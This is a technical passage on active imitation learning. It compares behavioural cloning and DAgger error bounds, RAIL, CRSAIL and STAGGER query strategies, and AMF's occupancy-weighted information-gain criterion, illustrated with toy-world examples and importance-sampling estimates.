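where $\mathbf{K}$ holds the covariances, given the data so far, between the expert's actions at those states. Every entry of $\mathbf{K}$ is 1 for the door, which makes the determinant 51. For the ten unrelated numbers, $\mathbf{K}$ is the identity matrix and the determinant is $2^{10}$.

Even 2.84 bits may be too high, because that figure depends on the noise being independent at each step, which Bagatella and colleagues also assume. If the demonstrator pushes too hard by the same amount throughout, all 50 labels contain the same error, and together they provide no more information than one label would.

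Dependence within trajectories also limits what a learner can guarantee. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* points out that the standard bound on a clone's error rate shrinks with the number of trajectories, not the number of labels, and that this rate cannot be improved even with only two candidate policies. Suppose the candidates differ only in what they do after a fuse blows, which happens at the start of one trajectory in a hundred. The learner cannot distinguish them using labels from the other 99 trajectories, however long those trajectories are.

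### Compounding error and DAgger

A clone's mistakes change the states it faces next. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 per step until its first mistake and nothing afterwards, and has a 0.001 chance of a mistake at each step. On average, it loses about 4.9 of the 100 available over 100 steps, and about 18.8 of 200 over 200 steps. Doubling the horizon almost quadruples the loss. If each mistake forfeited only the reward for its own step, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

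If the return lies between 0 and $R$ and the clone disagrees with the expert at a fraction $L$ of the steps in the expert's own trajectories, the clone's expected return falls short of the expert's by at most about $RHL$, where $H$ is the horizon. When each step can earn a reward of 1, $R$ equals $H$ and the bound grows with the square of the horizon. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that a process with only three states can reach this bound.

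DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, collects expert labels in the states the learner visits. The learner first trains on some demonstrations. It then runs its own policy, and the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner adds these labels to its dataset, retrains and repeats the process. If a clone in the toy world turns right by mistake and ends up in the pantry, the expert's label there is to go back to the hall. An expert that always goes left never reaches the pantry, so its demonstrations can't include that label.

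How much this helps depends on whether the expert could recover from a mistake. Let $\mu$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A wrong turn in the toy world's hall costs two steps in the kitchen, however long the horizon is. With $|\Pi|$ candidate policies and $n$ rounds, DAgger's loss is at most about

$$\mu H\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

whereas the older bound for behavioural cloning has $R$ in place of $\mu$. When a single mistake ruins the rest of the run, as when a bicycle falls over, $\mu$ can be as large as $R$ and the advantage disappears.

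### Whether longer tasks need more demonstrations

These bounds suggested that cloning needs many more demonstrations than DAgger when the horizon is long. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) attributes much of that gap to how the bounds were derived. The older argument bounds the mistake rate per step, then multiplies by $H$ to allow for a mistake anywhere in the trajectory. The newer one directly bounds the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert anywhere in a trajectory. Up to the first disagreement, both are in the same states, so this probability is the same whichever one is acting, and the error isn't amplified. A trajectory with a disagreement loses at most $R$ in reward.

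For an expert without randomness, a clone trained with the log loss on $n$ demonstrations therefore has a loss of at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The horizon does not appear, except through $R$ when every step earns a reward. If the clone in the earlier example behaved as this bound suggests, doubling the horizon with the same number of demonstrations would halve its chance of a mistake per step. Its loss would then double instead of quadrupling.

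The bound requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates. The improvement over the older bound also assumes that the number of candidates doesn't grow with $H$, which is reasonable if one network acts at every step. If each step has a separate policy, DAgger can still need fewer demonstrations. Otherwise interaction gives no general advantage. Even with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and $\mu=1$, there are problems where every method loses an amount of order $H/n$. If the expert acts randomly and every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with $H^2$, even if the learner can interact with the expert.

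The 2024 proof requires a clone that usually matches the expert's action exactly. This is possible when the action is pressing a button, but not when it is a motor command for a robot arm, which can take any real value. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems with stable systems, in which the effects of a disturbance die away quickly. Even in these systems, any smooth, deterministic clone makes errors in execution that are exponentially larger in $H$ than the errors achievable on the expert's own states. In the proof, the demonstrations fit two different combinations of system and expert. Copying the expert closely enough to fit the data destabilises at least one of the two systems, and the learner cannot tell which one it is in.

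More complex policies can avoid this result. In a simulation of such a system, ordinary cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions with a random process, did better and improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain cloning works if the expert's trajectories are sufficiently spread out, which is a reason to ask for varied demonstrations. If the system is unstable, however, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential error in general.

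Interaction can also help a learner that is too small to represent the expert's policy. According to *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), if such a learner can query the expert in states it visits itself, it may need to represent only the expert's value function, which gives the expected future return. So the 2024 result weakens the general case for interaction, but it does not show that a robot can do without it.

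### RAIL: choosing states with an ordinary active learner

DAgger requires the expert to label every state the learner visits, which is a lot of work. Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, proposed using an existing active learning algorithm to choose the states. Such algorithms are designed for i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) examples and need unlabelled inputs from the target distribution.

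A pool of states drawn evenly from everything the simulator can represent is a poor source of queries. Judah and colleagues give the example of balancing a bicycle. Once the bicycle has tipped too far, it will crash whatever the rider does. The learner may be very uncertain about the right action in such states and so query them repeatedly, but the answers don't help because a competent rider never reaches those states.

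Their algorithm, RAIL (Reduction-based Active Imitation Learning), takes its states from the learner's most recent policy instead:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Run the policy in a simulator and collect the states it visits. This needs no expert and no rewards.
3. Let the active learner query the expert at states of its choice from this supply, until it has a new policy that disagrees with the expert at no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them.
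4. Go back to step 2 with the new policy. Stop after $T$ rounds, where $T$ is the horizon.

Suppose the first policy in the toy world always turns right in the hall. The supply then contains only the hall and the pantry. A query in the hall corrects the turn, so the next supply contains the kitchen, where the learner can now query the expert. Any earlier query in the pantry was wasted, because the corrected policy no longer goes there.

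The proof that RAIL works shows that each round extends the policy's agreement with the expert by one step. Every policy begins from the same distribution of starting states. An error rate of $\varepsilon$, averaged over $T$ steps, could fall entirely on the first step, so the first new policy agrees with the expert there with probability at least $1-T\varepsilon$. If it agrees, it reaches the expert's second state, and the next round trains on that state too. Each further round lowers the probability of agreement by at most another $T\varepsilon$, so after $T$ rounds the policy agrees with the expert throughout a trajectory with probability at least $1-T^2\varepsilon$. A disagreement reduces the return by at most $T$, the largest possible return, so the expected loss is at most $\varepsilon T^3$.

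An earlier method, forward training, has a bound of $\varepsilon T^2$, but it learns a separate policy for each step, which is impractical for long tasks.

RAIL's label complexity, the number of labels it needs, depends on how well the active learner does on each supply. Write $N_a(\varepsilon,\delta,D)$ for the labels that the active learner needs to reach error $\varepsilon$ on distribution $D$ with probability $1-\delta$, and $N_p(\varepsilon,\delta)$ for the labels that a passive learner needs. To guarantee a loss of at most $\varepsilon$, the two approaches need

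$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}N_a\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{T^3},\frac{\delta}{T},d_{t-1}\right)\quad\text{(RAIL)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad T\,N_p\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{T^2},\delta\right)\quad\text{(passive)},$$

where $d_{t-1}$ is the distribution of states under the previous round's policy. The 2012 paper treated the active learner's savings as independent of the distribution. A fuller version by Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014), in *Active Imitation Learning*, gives the conditions. If the expert's policy is among the candidates, and the region where nearly correct policies disagree with it shrinks in proportion to their error, RAIL needs on the order of $T\log(T^3/\varepsilon)$ labels and the passive learner $T^3/\varepsilon$. With $T=100$ and an allowed loss of 1, and ignoring constants, that is about 1,400 labels against a million. In the worst case, RAIL could need $T$ times as many labels as the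 passive learner.

The passive figure comes from the older theory. The 2024 bound for behavioural cloning implies roughly $T^2/\varepsilon$ labels, or 10,000 in this example, if the number of candidate policies is fixed. RAIL would still need fewer under the favourable conditions, but its advantage is much smaller than in the original comparison.

RAIL-DA, the version Judah and colleagues recommend in practice, keeps all its labels and rebuilds its supply of candidate states after every query. It trains five policies on random resamples of the data and simulates each one. It then multiplies the entropy of the five policies' votes at each state by the density of simulated states nearby, and queries the state with the highest product. Including the density makes the learner less likely to ask about a state that only one badly trained policy reaches.

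In cart-pole, where the learner moves a cart to balance a pole, RAIL-DA reached the best possible performance after 30 to 35 queries. A learner that queried each state along the expert's trajectory needed about 100 queries to get close. In the bicycle task, RAIL-DA reached expert performance after just over 50 queries, while learners that sampled the whole state space used almost all their queries on states where the bicycle had fallen or could not be saved. A variant of RAIL-DA that asked 100 queries before rebuilding its supply of states to query got worse at first, because those states came from policies that soon crashed.

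In a driving simulator, however, choosing the most uncertain state from the whole state space worked about as well as RAIL-DA, because the learner could learn something useful from a label in almost any traffic situation. So an arbitrary pool does harm only if it contains many states that are irrelevant to the expert. The experts for balancing and driving were computer programs, so those results measure the number of labels, not human effort.

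### Deciding when to ask during a run

A learner can also run its policy and pause to ask the expert whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Judah and colleagues tested one such method, confidence-based autonomy. In cart-pole, the learner became confident too early, stopped asking and never reached the expert's level. They tried other ways of setting the threshold but found none that worked across all their tasks.

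Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, set the threshold from data. Their method, CRSAIL, starts with a clone trained on some demonstrations. It measures how unfamiliar a state is by the distance to the fifth-nearest expert-labelled state. To calibrate the threshold, it runs the first clone, collects $N$ states and computes this distance for each. The threshold is the $\lceil(N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest distance, where the user sets $\alpha$. During training, the learner finishes each run, asks the expert to label the states whose distances exceed the threshold, and retrains, so the expert never has to take over while the robot is moving.

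Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives such thresholds a guarantee. If new states were exchangeable with the calibration states, meaning that their order carried no information, the learner would query at most a fraction $\alpha$ of them on average. That condition fails here because the policy changes during training and neighbouring states in a run are correlated. Firouzkouhi and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the guarantee as an ideal. In their main experiments they set $\alpha$ to 0.93 or 0.95, so nearly every state the first clone visits counts as unfamiliar. The query rate falls as labelled states accumulate, and they keep the threshold fixed because recalibrating it would keep the rate high.

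They tested CRSAIL on three simulated tasks with 25 runs each, using policies trained by reinforcement learning as the experts. The table gives the total number of labels as a percentage of DAgger's and compares CRSAIL with whichever other method used the fewest labels. Those methods queried the expert when several policies disagreed, and ThriftyDAgger also queried when a state looked unsafe.

| Task | CRSAIL | Best other method | Difference |
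|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 3.4% | ThriftyDAgger, 9.8% | 65% fewer labels |
| Pushing an object with an arm | 28.3% | EnsembleDAgger, 54.2% | 48% fewer labels |
| Hopping on one leg | 36.7% | ThriftyDAgger, 27.6% | 33% more labels |

CRSAIL reached at least 95% of the expert's return in all runs of the first two tasks and in 24 of 25 hopping runs. Firouzkouhi and colleagues attribute the weaker hopping result to the expert usually falling after a few hops, which meant that familiar states included failures.

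The totals overstate the savings for someone who would stop training once the robot performs well. In the pushing task with 1,000 initial examples, CRSAIL needed 260 labels on average to reach expert level and EnsembleDAgger needed 293, a small difference given how much the runs varied. By the end of training, CRSAIL had used 708 labels and EnsembleDAgger had used 1,415. Most of the saving in that setting came from requesting fewer labels after the policy was already good.

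CRSAIL also does not estimate information gain. Measuring distance to labelled states avoids repeated questions at a familiar pillar where the expert passes on either side at random, but it can prompt questions in new states where the learner could already predict the action. A fallen bicycle would also look unfamiliar the first few times it appeared.

### State labels or whole demonstrations

Requesting a whole demonstration instead of a label at a chosen state changes how much control the learner has and what the expert must do. Some methods that infer the expert's reward also let the learner choose the start state of a demonstration.

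| Query | What the learner controls | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| Label at any state | the exact state | judges one situation out of context |
| Labels from the learner's run | which of the visited states to ask about | judges situations that the learner got into |
| Demonstration from a start state | the first state | acts from there onwards |
| Demonstration of a task | the task | performs the task from beginning to end |

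Whether state labels are worth their cost depends on whether one counts trajectories or labelled states. The 2024 analysis counts trajectories. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states and assume that one interactive label costs $C\ge 1$ times as much as one state-action pair from a demonstration. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one visited state at random, asks the expert to label it and updates the policy immediately. For the same total labelling cost, STAGGER has a better guarantee than behavioural cloning if $C$ is much smaller than $R/\mu$, where $R$ is the maximum return and $\mu$ is the most return that a single mistake can lose. If $R$ is 1,000 and $\mu$ is 10, for example, this condition holds when $C$ is far below 100.

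Li and Zhang compared STAGGER with cloning on four simulated control tasks of 1,000 steps each. STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels on several tasks, although its advantage was smaller on the easier ones. Li and Zhang also propose starting with demonstrations and then asking for state labels, with a guarantee not much worse than that of either source alone.

The values of $C$ were assumed, not measured on people, and $C$ probably varies a lot between tasks. Someone looking at a single web page can easily say which button to press. Naming the right movement for seven joints of a motionless robot arm is much harder than steering the arm through the task, which also records hundreds of labels. For such a robot, whole demonstrations may give the learner more information for the same effort, even though many of their labels are redundant. The learner then has to decide which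 task to request by estimating what an entire demonstration would add.

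## Information gain about the expert policy over its occupancy

AMF scores a task by how much a demonstration of it would reduce the learner's uncertainty about the expert's actions, counting only the states the expert passes through in the tasks the robot will have to perform. If $D_{n-1}$ stands for the first $n-1$ requested tasks and their demonstrations, Bagatella and colleagues choose the next task by

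$$c_n=\arg\max_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mu_c,\ (s_0,s_1,\dots)\sim\tau(c)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathcal{I}\big(\pi(s_t,c);\,\tau(c')\mid D_{n-1}\big)\right].$$

In this formula, the candidate $c'$ is a task the learner might request, and $c$ is a task the robot may have to perform later. A demonstration of making an omelette may be worth requesting partly because it shows how to crack an egg, which the robot also has to do for pancakes.

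In principle, one would score a candidate as follows:

1. Draw a target task $c$ from $\mu_c$, the distribution of tasks the robot will face.
2. Draw a trajectory from $\tau(c)$, the distribution of the expert's trajectories for that task, and keep only its states.
3. At each state $s_t$, treat the expert's noise-free action $\pi(s_t,c)$ as the unknown. Work out how many bits a demonstration of $c'$ would provide about it, beyond what $D_{n-1}$ already provides.
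4. Add up the bits over the $H$ steps, and average the totals over many draws.

The candidate does not have to be a likely target. The learner may request a task that the robot will never perform if the demonstration would reveal enough about the tasks it will perform.

When there are finitely many tasks and states, the score is

$$\sum_{c}\mu_c(c)\sum_{s}\bar d_c(s)\;\mathcal{I}\big(\pi(s,c);\,\tau(c')\mid D_{n-1}\big),$$

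where $\bar d_c(s)$ is the expert's fixed-horizon occupancy for task $c$. This weighting explains the words "over its occupancy" in the usual description of AMF. EPIG, the rule from Bickford Smith and colleagues, has the same structure, with a distribution of test inputs in place of the occupancy.

States are weighted by how often the expert visits them, so the pantry in the toy world has zero weight, even though a clone that took a wrong turn into it would need to have learned how to leave.

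The sum has no discount factor, even though Bagatella and colleagues measure performance by discounted return. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward at step 50 adds about 60% as much to the return as the same reward at step 0, but uncertainty about the action has equal weight in the sum at both steps.

In the formal version, the expectation is also taken over the trajectories the expert might have produced for the earlier tasks. The actual demonstrations therefore cannot affect the next choice, so the whole sequence of tasks is fixed in advance, as Bagatella and colleagues point out. The algorithm they run uses the recorded trajectories instead, so its choices depend on where the expert went.

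### The entropy form

By the definition of mutual information, each term of the sum is a difference between two entropies:

$$\mathcal{I}\big(\pi(s_t,c);\tau(c')\mid D_{n-1}\big)=\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(s_t,c)\mid D_{n-1}\big)-\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(s_t,c)\mid \tau(c'),D_{n-1}\big).$$

The first entropy is the learner's present uncertainty about the action. It does not involve $c'$, so it is the same for every candidate and cannot affect the ranking. Maximising the information is therefore equivalent to minimising the entropy that remains:

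$$c_n=\arg\min_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mu_c,\ (s_0,\dots)\sim\tau(c),\ \tau'\sim\tau(c')}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(s_t,c)\mid c',\tau',D_{n-1}\big)\right].$$

Here $\tau'$ is an imagined demonstration of the candidate task. The learner adds $\tau'$ to the data, computes how uncertain it would still be about the expert's actions in the target tasks, and requests a demonstration of the task that would leave the least uncertainty on average.

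If the policy is a Gaussian process, the entropy of an action with variance $\sigma^2$ is $\frac12\log_2(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$ bits. The learner then minimises the average logarithm of the remaining variance. That variance depends on which states are labelled but not on the values of the action labels, so the imagined demonstration needs only states.

### Only the actions count

A demonstration contains states as well as actions, and the short formula does not say whether both count as information. In their appendix, Bagatella and colleagues write the information term more precisely as

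$$\mathcal{I}\big(\pi(s_t,c);\,\tilde\pi(\tau',c')\mid D_{n-1}\big),$$

where $\tilde\pi(\tau',c')$ stands for the noisy expert's actions at the states of $\tau'$. The states determine which actions the learner sees labelled, but they do not count as evidence themselves.

This usually loses no information, because the policy enters the probability of a trajectory only through the factors $\pi(a_t\mid s_t,c)$. Given the current state and the expert's action, the next state depends only on the dynamics, so observing it gives the learner no more information about the policy.

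The exception is a learner whose beliefs connect the policy to the dynamics. If a car skids at one bend, the road is probably icy, and a skilled driver will probably brake earlier for the next one. A learner that knew the expert was skilled could predict the earlier braking from the skid alone. AMF's model cannot make this inference because it places a distribution directly on the policy, without connecting it to the dynamics.

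### Information over an occupancy, not about one

In "information gain about the expert policy over its occupancy", the unknowns are actions, and the occupancy only determines how heavily each one is weighted. The phrase could be misread to mean that the learner treats the occupancy measure as unknown and chooses demonstrations to identify it. The poster for the same paper describes the criterion as information about the policy "over its target occupancy", and Bagatella and colleagues specify that the weighting uses the target tasks.

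The distinction matters when the learner does not know the dynamics. Suppose it knows the expert's whole policy in the toy world: go left in the hall, stay in the kitchen, and leave the pantry. But someone may have swapped the two rooms, so "left" is equally likely to lead to the kitchen or the pantry. Over three steps, the expected visits to the hall, kitchen and pantry are either 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1. One demonstration would show which is correct, so it provides one bit of information about the occupancy. It provides none about the policy, and AMF's criterion scores it at zero. Zero is the right score for behavioural cloning, because the learner can already copy the expert in either room.

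Conversely, the learner can be certain of the state occupancy but not of the policy. Suppose it knows the dynamics and knows that the expert will enter the kitchen, but not which hand the expert will use to push the door. The choice of hand doesn't affect where the expert goes next, so the state occupancy is already certain, but the criterion can still assign one bit to learning which hand the expert uses. State-action occupancy would include the choice of hand, so information gain about it would be closer to information gain about the policy.

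AMF's criterion would still not equal the information gain about the occupancy. If one unknown number determines the expert's action at 50 steps, AMF's criterion counts the information about that number at each of the 50 steps, while the information gain about the occupancy counts it only once.

Finding out where the expert goes can also help the learner choose later queries. If the learner does not know how to leave the pantry, it would help to know whether the expert ever goes there. AMF can use this information after a demonstration reveals it, because the weights change. But AMF's score for a demonstration does not include the value of improving the weights.

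### Three tasks with a shared action

A small example shows the effect of the weighting. A robot has three possible tasks, each two steps long, with target weights of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. Tasks A and B begin with the same action, such as opening a cupboard, and the learner knows this. The expert's actions depend on five independent, normally distributed unknowns, and each label has noise of variance 1. A label of an unknown with variance $v$ therefore provides $\frac12\log_2(1+v)$ bits about it.

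| Unknown | Variance | Tasks that use it | Total target weight | Bits from one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 1 | A and B | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| $a$ | 1 | A | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| $b$ | 0.25 | B | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| $v$ | 1 | C | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| $w$ | 4 | C | 0.2 | 1.16 |

The unweighted sum of the information in each demonstration is 1.00 bits for A, 0.66 for B and 1.66 for C. A learner that simply maximized information about the expert policy would request C, because $w$ is so uncertain.

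AMF's criterion multiplies each gain by the weight of its unknown. Task A scores $0.8\times0.50+0.4\times0.50=0.60$, task B scores 0.46 and task C scores 0.33, so the learner requests A. The entropy form gives the same ranking. Apart from a constant, the weighted entropy would be $-0.80$ after A, $-0.66$ after B and $-0.53$ after C. (The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, and only the differences matter here.)

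The demonstration of A halves the variances of $u$ and $a$. Repeating the calculation gives the following choices:

| Round | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.33 | A |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.33 | A |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.33 | C |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.14 | A |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.14 | A or B |

C's score stays at 0.33 for the first three rounds because A provides no information about $v$ or $w$. C's low target weight delays its selection, but the learner requests it once two demonstrations have reduced A's value enough.

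The first two demonstrations help with task B even though neither shows B, because they reduce the variance of $u$ from 1 to 1/3. Of A's initial score of 0.60, 0.20 comes from information about B. If A and B began with separate, equally uncertain actions, A would score only 0.40, and the learner would request C in the second round. Bagatella and colleagues make the same point about AMF in general, noting that it can choose a task whose demonstration helps with others because it uses the entropy of several tasks together.

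A fourth task with zero target weight could also be useful. If its demonstration contained $u$ and $v$, it would score $0.8\times0.50+0.2\times0.50=0.50$ in the first round, higher than both B and C. The learner would request it if the expert could not demonstrate A.

This kind of transfer is only as reliable as the learner's model. If the kernel assigned A and B a high similarity but they needed different first actions, the variance for B would still fall, and the learner would query B too rarely.

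In this example, the criterion is only slightly better than dividing the demonstrations equally. Using the criterion for three rounds gives demonstrations of A, A and C, which reduce the weighted uncertainty by 1.28 bits. One demonstration of each task would reduce it by 1.23 bits. Choosing the highest unweighted total each time would give C, A and C, which would reduce it by 1.08 bits.

### How returns diminish

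The scores for A fall because each new label of the same unknown adds less information. But when many steps depend on one unknown, the score can stay high long after the learner has a good estimate of it.

Suppose the heavy door and the ten-step task from earlier have equal target weights. A demonstration gains 2.84 bits for the door and 5 bits for the ten-step task. The criterion counts the 2.84 bits about the force at all 50 target steps, so before weighting, the door scores 50 × 2.84 = 142 and the ten-step task scores 5.

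The criterion therefore correctly accounts for the overlap between the 50 labels in the demonstration, but it adds up the information about the 50 actions in the target task as if they were independent. Hübotter and colleagues call this the mean-marginal form and note that it ignores dependence between targets.

Counting the force 50 times is sensible up to a point, because an error in it would affect 50 actions. But the first demonstration reduces its variance to 1/51, and the second only reduces it further to 1/101. That is still a gain of about half a bit at each step, so the door scores 24.6 and is chosen again. The learner would request seven demonstrations of the door before its first demonstration of the ten-step task. A score based on the sum of the variances, like VTL, would switch to the ten-step task after one, because the second door demonstration reduces that sum by only 0.5,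 compared with 5 for the other task.

Scores can also rise from one round to the next, as with the parcel and the two scales. In an extreme example from Hübotter and colleagues, the target is whether two independent coin flips differ, so neither flip alone provides any information about it. If the only target action depended on whether the flips differ, and each flip appeared in a different task's demonstration, the criterion would score both tasks at zero.

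### Uncertainty about an action is not its cost

The criterion has no term for reward. In the three-task example, the score of C is still 0.33 if an error in $w$ breaks a glass and an error in any other action wastes a second. The owner can raise C's target weight, but that also raises the weight of $v$, and no choice of $\mu_c$ can make one moment of a task count more than another.

In the theory behind AMF, Bagatella and colleagues bound the lost return by the average error in the action multiplied by a single constant, the steepest rate at which changing an action could change the expert's expected return in any state. Because this constant is a worst case over all states, the bound treats a mistake made while carrying an empty cup as if it could lower the return as much as one made while pouring boiling water.

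In a simple simulation, the more informative demonstrations also raised the return more. Bagatella and colleagues trained a Gaussian-process policy on 50 demonstrations of moving a point from the centre of a circle to targets on its upper half. They then calculated the criterion for 100 targets around the whole circle. It favoured targets on the lower half, where a new demonstration also raised the average return most. But the reward was the negative distance to the target, and the environment was the same in every direction, so a given error lowered the return by about the same amount everywhere. The simulation therefore could not test how the criterion performs when the most uncertain actions have the least effect on the return.

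The total information gained also doesn't measure whether the learner can finish a task. Suppose two equally likely tasks each require two correct choices, and the learner would otherwise guess between two options each time. A demonstration that taught one choice in each task would score the same as one that taught both choices in a single task. The learner would succeed half the time in each task after the first demonstration, but would average 62.5% after the second, because it would always succeed in one task and succeed a quarter of the time in the other.

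Jacobson and colleagues address this by considering which tasks a new demonstration would make possible. In their simulation, a robot arm fetches canisters from a shelf, and short "bridge" demonstrations connect things it can already do. They also tested a version of AMF that ranked these bridges by information about the policy. Over five runs, 67 of its 100 requests were for bridges that led straight to the end of a task. These bridges averaged 7.94 steps and were followed by a net loss of 19 solved tasks. Another 21 requests were for bridges to starting arrangements of the shelf, from which the robot already had demonstrations to follow. These averaged 1.43 steps and were followed by a net gain of 98 solved tasks. Jacobson and colleagues designed the simulation to test the value of such connections, so the contrast may be smaller elsewhere.

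Their analysis also shows that changing the target of the information is not enough to measure usefulness. If the learner can perform every acquired skill perfectly, the information a bridge request provides about which tasks will be reachable is

$$\mathcal{H}(p)\,\Delta,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the expert can demonstrate the bridge, $\mathcal{H}(p)$ is the entropy of that yes-or-no outcome, and $\Delta$ is the share of target tasks the bridge would make possible. A bridge that unlocked 12 of 72 equally likely tasks would be worth 1/6 of a bit if $p$ were 1/2. If the expert could certainly demonstrate it, it would be worth nothing, because the learner would already know the outcome. Jacobson and colleagues therefore rank bridges by the gain in reachable tasks and leave out the entropy. Other rules keep the information measure but make rewards or regret the target, so that uncertainty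 matters only where it could affect a decision.

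## Estimating the states an expert would visit

To score a request for an omelette, AMF needs the states the expert would visit while making one. If the expert has never demonstrated an omelette, the learner has no omelette trajectories and can only get one by making the request it is trying to score.

The problem affects two parts of the criterion. The learner needs trajectories for each target task to determine which states to weight, and a trajectory for the candidate task to predict what the demonstration would contain.

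### Reweighting earlier demonstrations

Bagatella and colleagues reuse demonstrations from other tasks through importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution using samples from another. It gives more weight to samples that are more likely under the first distribution than under the second.

Suppose the learner has $n-1$ demonstrations, of tasks $c_1,\dots,c_{n-1}$. It treats them as draws from an equal mixture of those tasks' trajectory distributions. To estimate an average for another task $c$, it weights each trajectory $\tau$ by its probability under $c$ divided by its probability under the mixture:

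$$w(\tau,c)=\frac{(n-1)\,\mu_0(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid s_t,c)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\mu_0(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid s_t,c_i)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}.$$

The starting probability and the transition probabilities are the same for every task, so they cancel:

$$w(\tau,c)=\frac{(n-1)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t,c)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t,c_i)}.$$

The learner therefore needs only the probability of the recorded actions if the expert were performing task $c$, not a model of how eggs break or pans slide.

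For example, suppose the expert in the toy world goes left in the hall with probability 0.9 when fetching a cup, and right with probability 0.9 when fetching a tin. After that it stays in whichever room it entered, whatever the task. The learner has one demonstration of each task. The cup demonstration ended in the kitchen and the tin demonstration ended in the pantry. To estimate where the expert would go to fetch a napkin, the learner uses its current policy for that task, which goes left with probability 0.7. The kitchen trajectory gets a weight of $2\times0.7/(0.9+0.1)=1.4$ and the pantry trajectory gets $2\times0.3/(0.1+0.9)=0.6$. The kitchen trajectory includes two steps in the kitchen, so the estimated number of kitchen visits is $\frac12(1.4\times2+0.6\times0)=1.4$, the same average that running the policy would give.

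The cancellation works because the tasks are different goals in a single environment. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each task its own dynamics and distribution of starting observations. If omelette demonstrations always start with eggs on the counter and pancake demonstrations never do, the starting probabilities do not cancel, and a pancake demonstration should have zero weight for the omelette task, however similar the actions are.

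### The estimator and its cost

Each recorded demonstration can serve both as a sample of the states in a target task and as an imagined answer to the query. Let $\hat{\mathcal C}$ be a set of target tasks sampled from $\mu_c$, or all of them if there are few. The estimate of the entropy left after a demonstration of $c'$ is

$$\frac{1}{|\hat{\mathcal C}|\,(n-1)^2}\sum_{c\in\hat{\mathcal C}}\ \sum_{\tau,\tau'\in D_{n-1}} w(\tau',c')\,w(\tau,c)\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathcal H\big(\pi(s_t,c)\mid c',\tau',D_{n-1}\big),$$

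where the states $s_t$ come from $\tau$. The learner requests the task with the lowest value.

The number of terms grows linearly with the number of sampled target tasks and quadratically with the number of rounds. With five target tasks and 20 demonstrations, scoring each candidate requires $5\times20^2=2{,}000$ terms, and with 40 demonstrations it requires 8,000. Sampling a fixed number of past trajectories removes the dependence on the number of rounds. In the experiments with neural networks, choosing a task took less than a second per round. For a continuous range of tasks, Bagatella and colleagues scored 100 random candidates and chose the best.

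The formula has a flaw that can change which task the learner requests. The entropy form of the criterion omits the learner's current uncertainty because it is the same for every candidate. This omission is valid only if each candidate's weights average to 1. They do in the napkin example, but in general they do only in expectation, and only if the weights are correct.

Suppose a demonstration of task X would leave 100 bits of entropy and one of task Y would leave 120, but X's weights average 1 and Y's average 0.5. The estimates are then 100 and 60, so the learner requests Y, the worse option. Expressing the same actions in units 16 times larger lowers the entropy of each action by 4 bits, or 200 bits over 50 steps. The true entropies are now $-100$ and $-80$, the estimates are $-100$ and $-40$, and the learner requests X. A change of units should not affect the choice. Dividing each candidate's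 weights by their average would prevent this, but the published formula omits that step.

### Small ratios multiplied over many steps

The weight contains a product over every step, so small differences between tasks compound. If each action in a trajectory is 1.1 times as likely under a new task as under every demonstrated task, the weight after 50 steps is about 117. If each action is 0.9 times as likely, the weight is about 0.005. The first trajectory counts about 23,000 times as much as the second.

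The lengths in this table are those of the demonstrations in AMF's experiments.

| Experiment | Steps | Weight at 1.1 per step | Weight at 0.9 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point to a circle | 5 | 1.6 | 0.59 |
| FrankaKitchen and Metaworld (simulated robot arms) | about 50 | 117 | 0.005 |
| WidowX (another simulated arm) | 100 | 13,800 | 0.00003 |
| Robomimic (precise manipulation) | up to 700 | about $10^{29}$ | about $10^{-32}$ |

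If the expert has already demonstrated a task $k$ times, that task's likelihood appears $k$ times in the denominator, so its weights cannot exceed $(n-1)/k$, or $n-1$ if there is only one demonstration. A single trajectory can still dominate the average. For a task the expert has never demonstrated, the weights have no upper limit.

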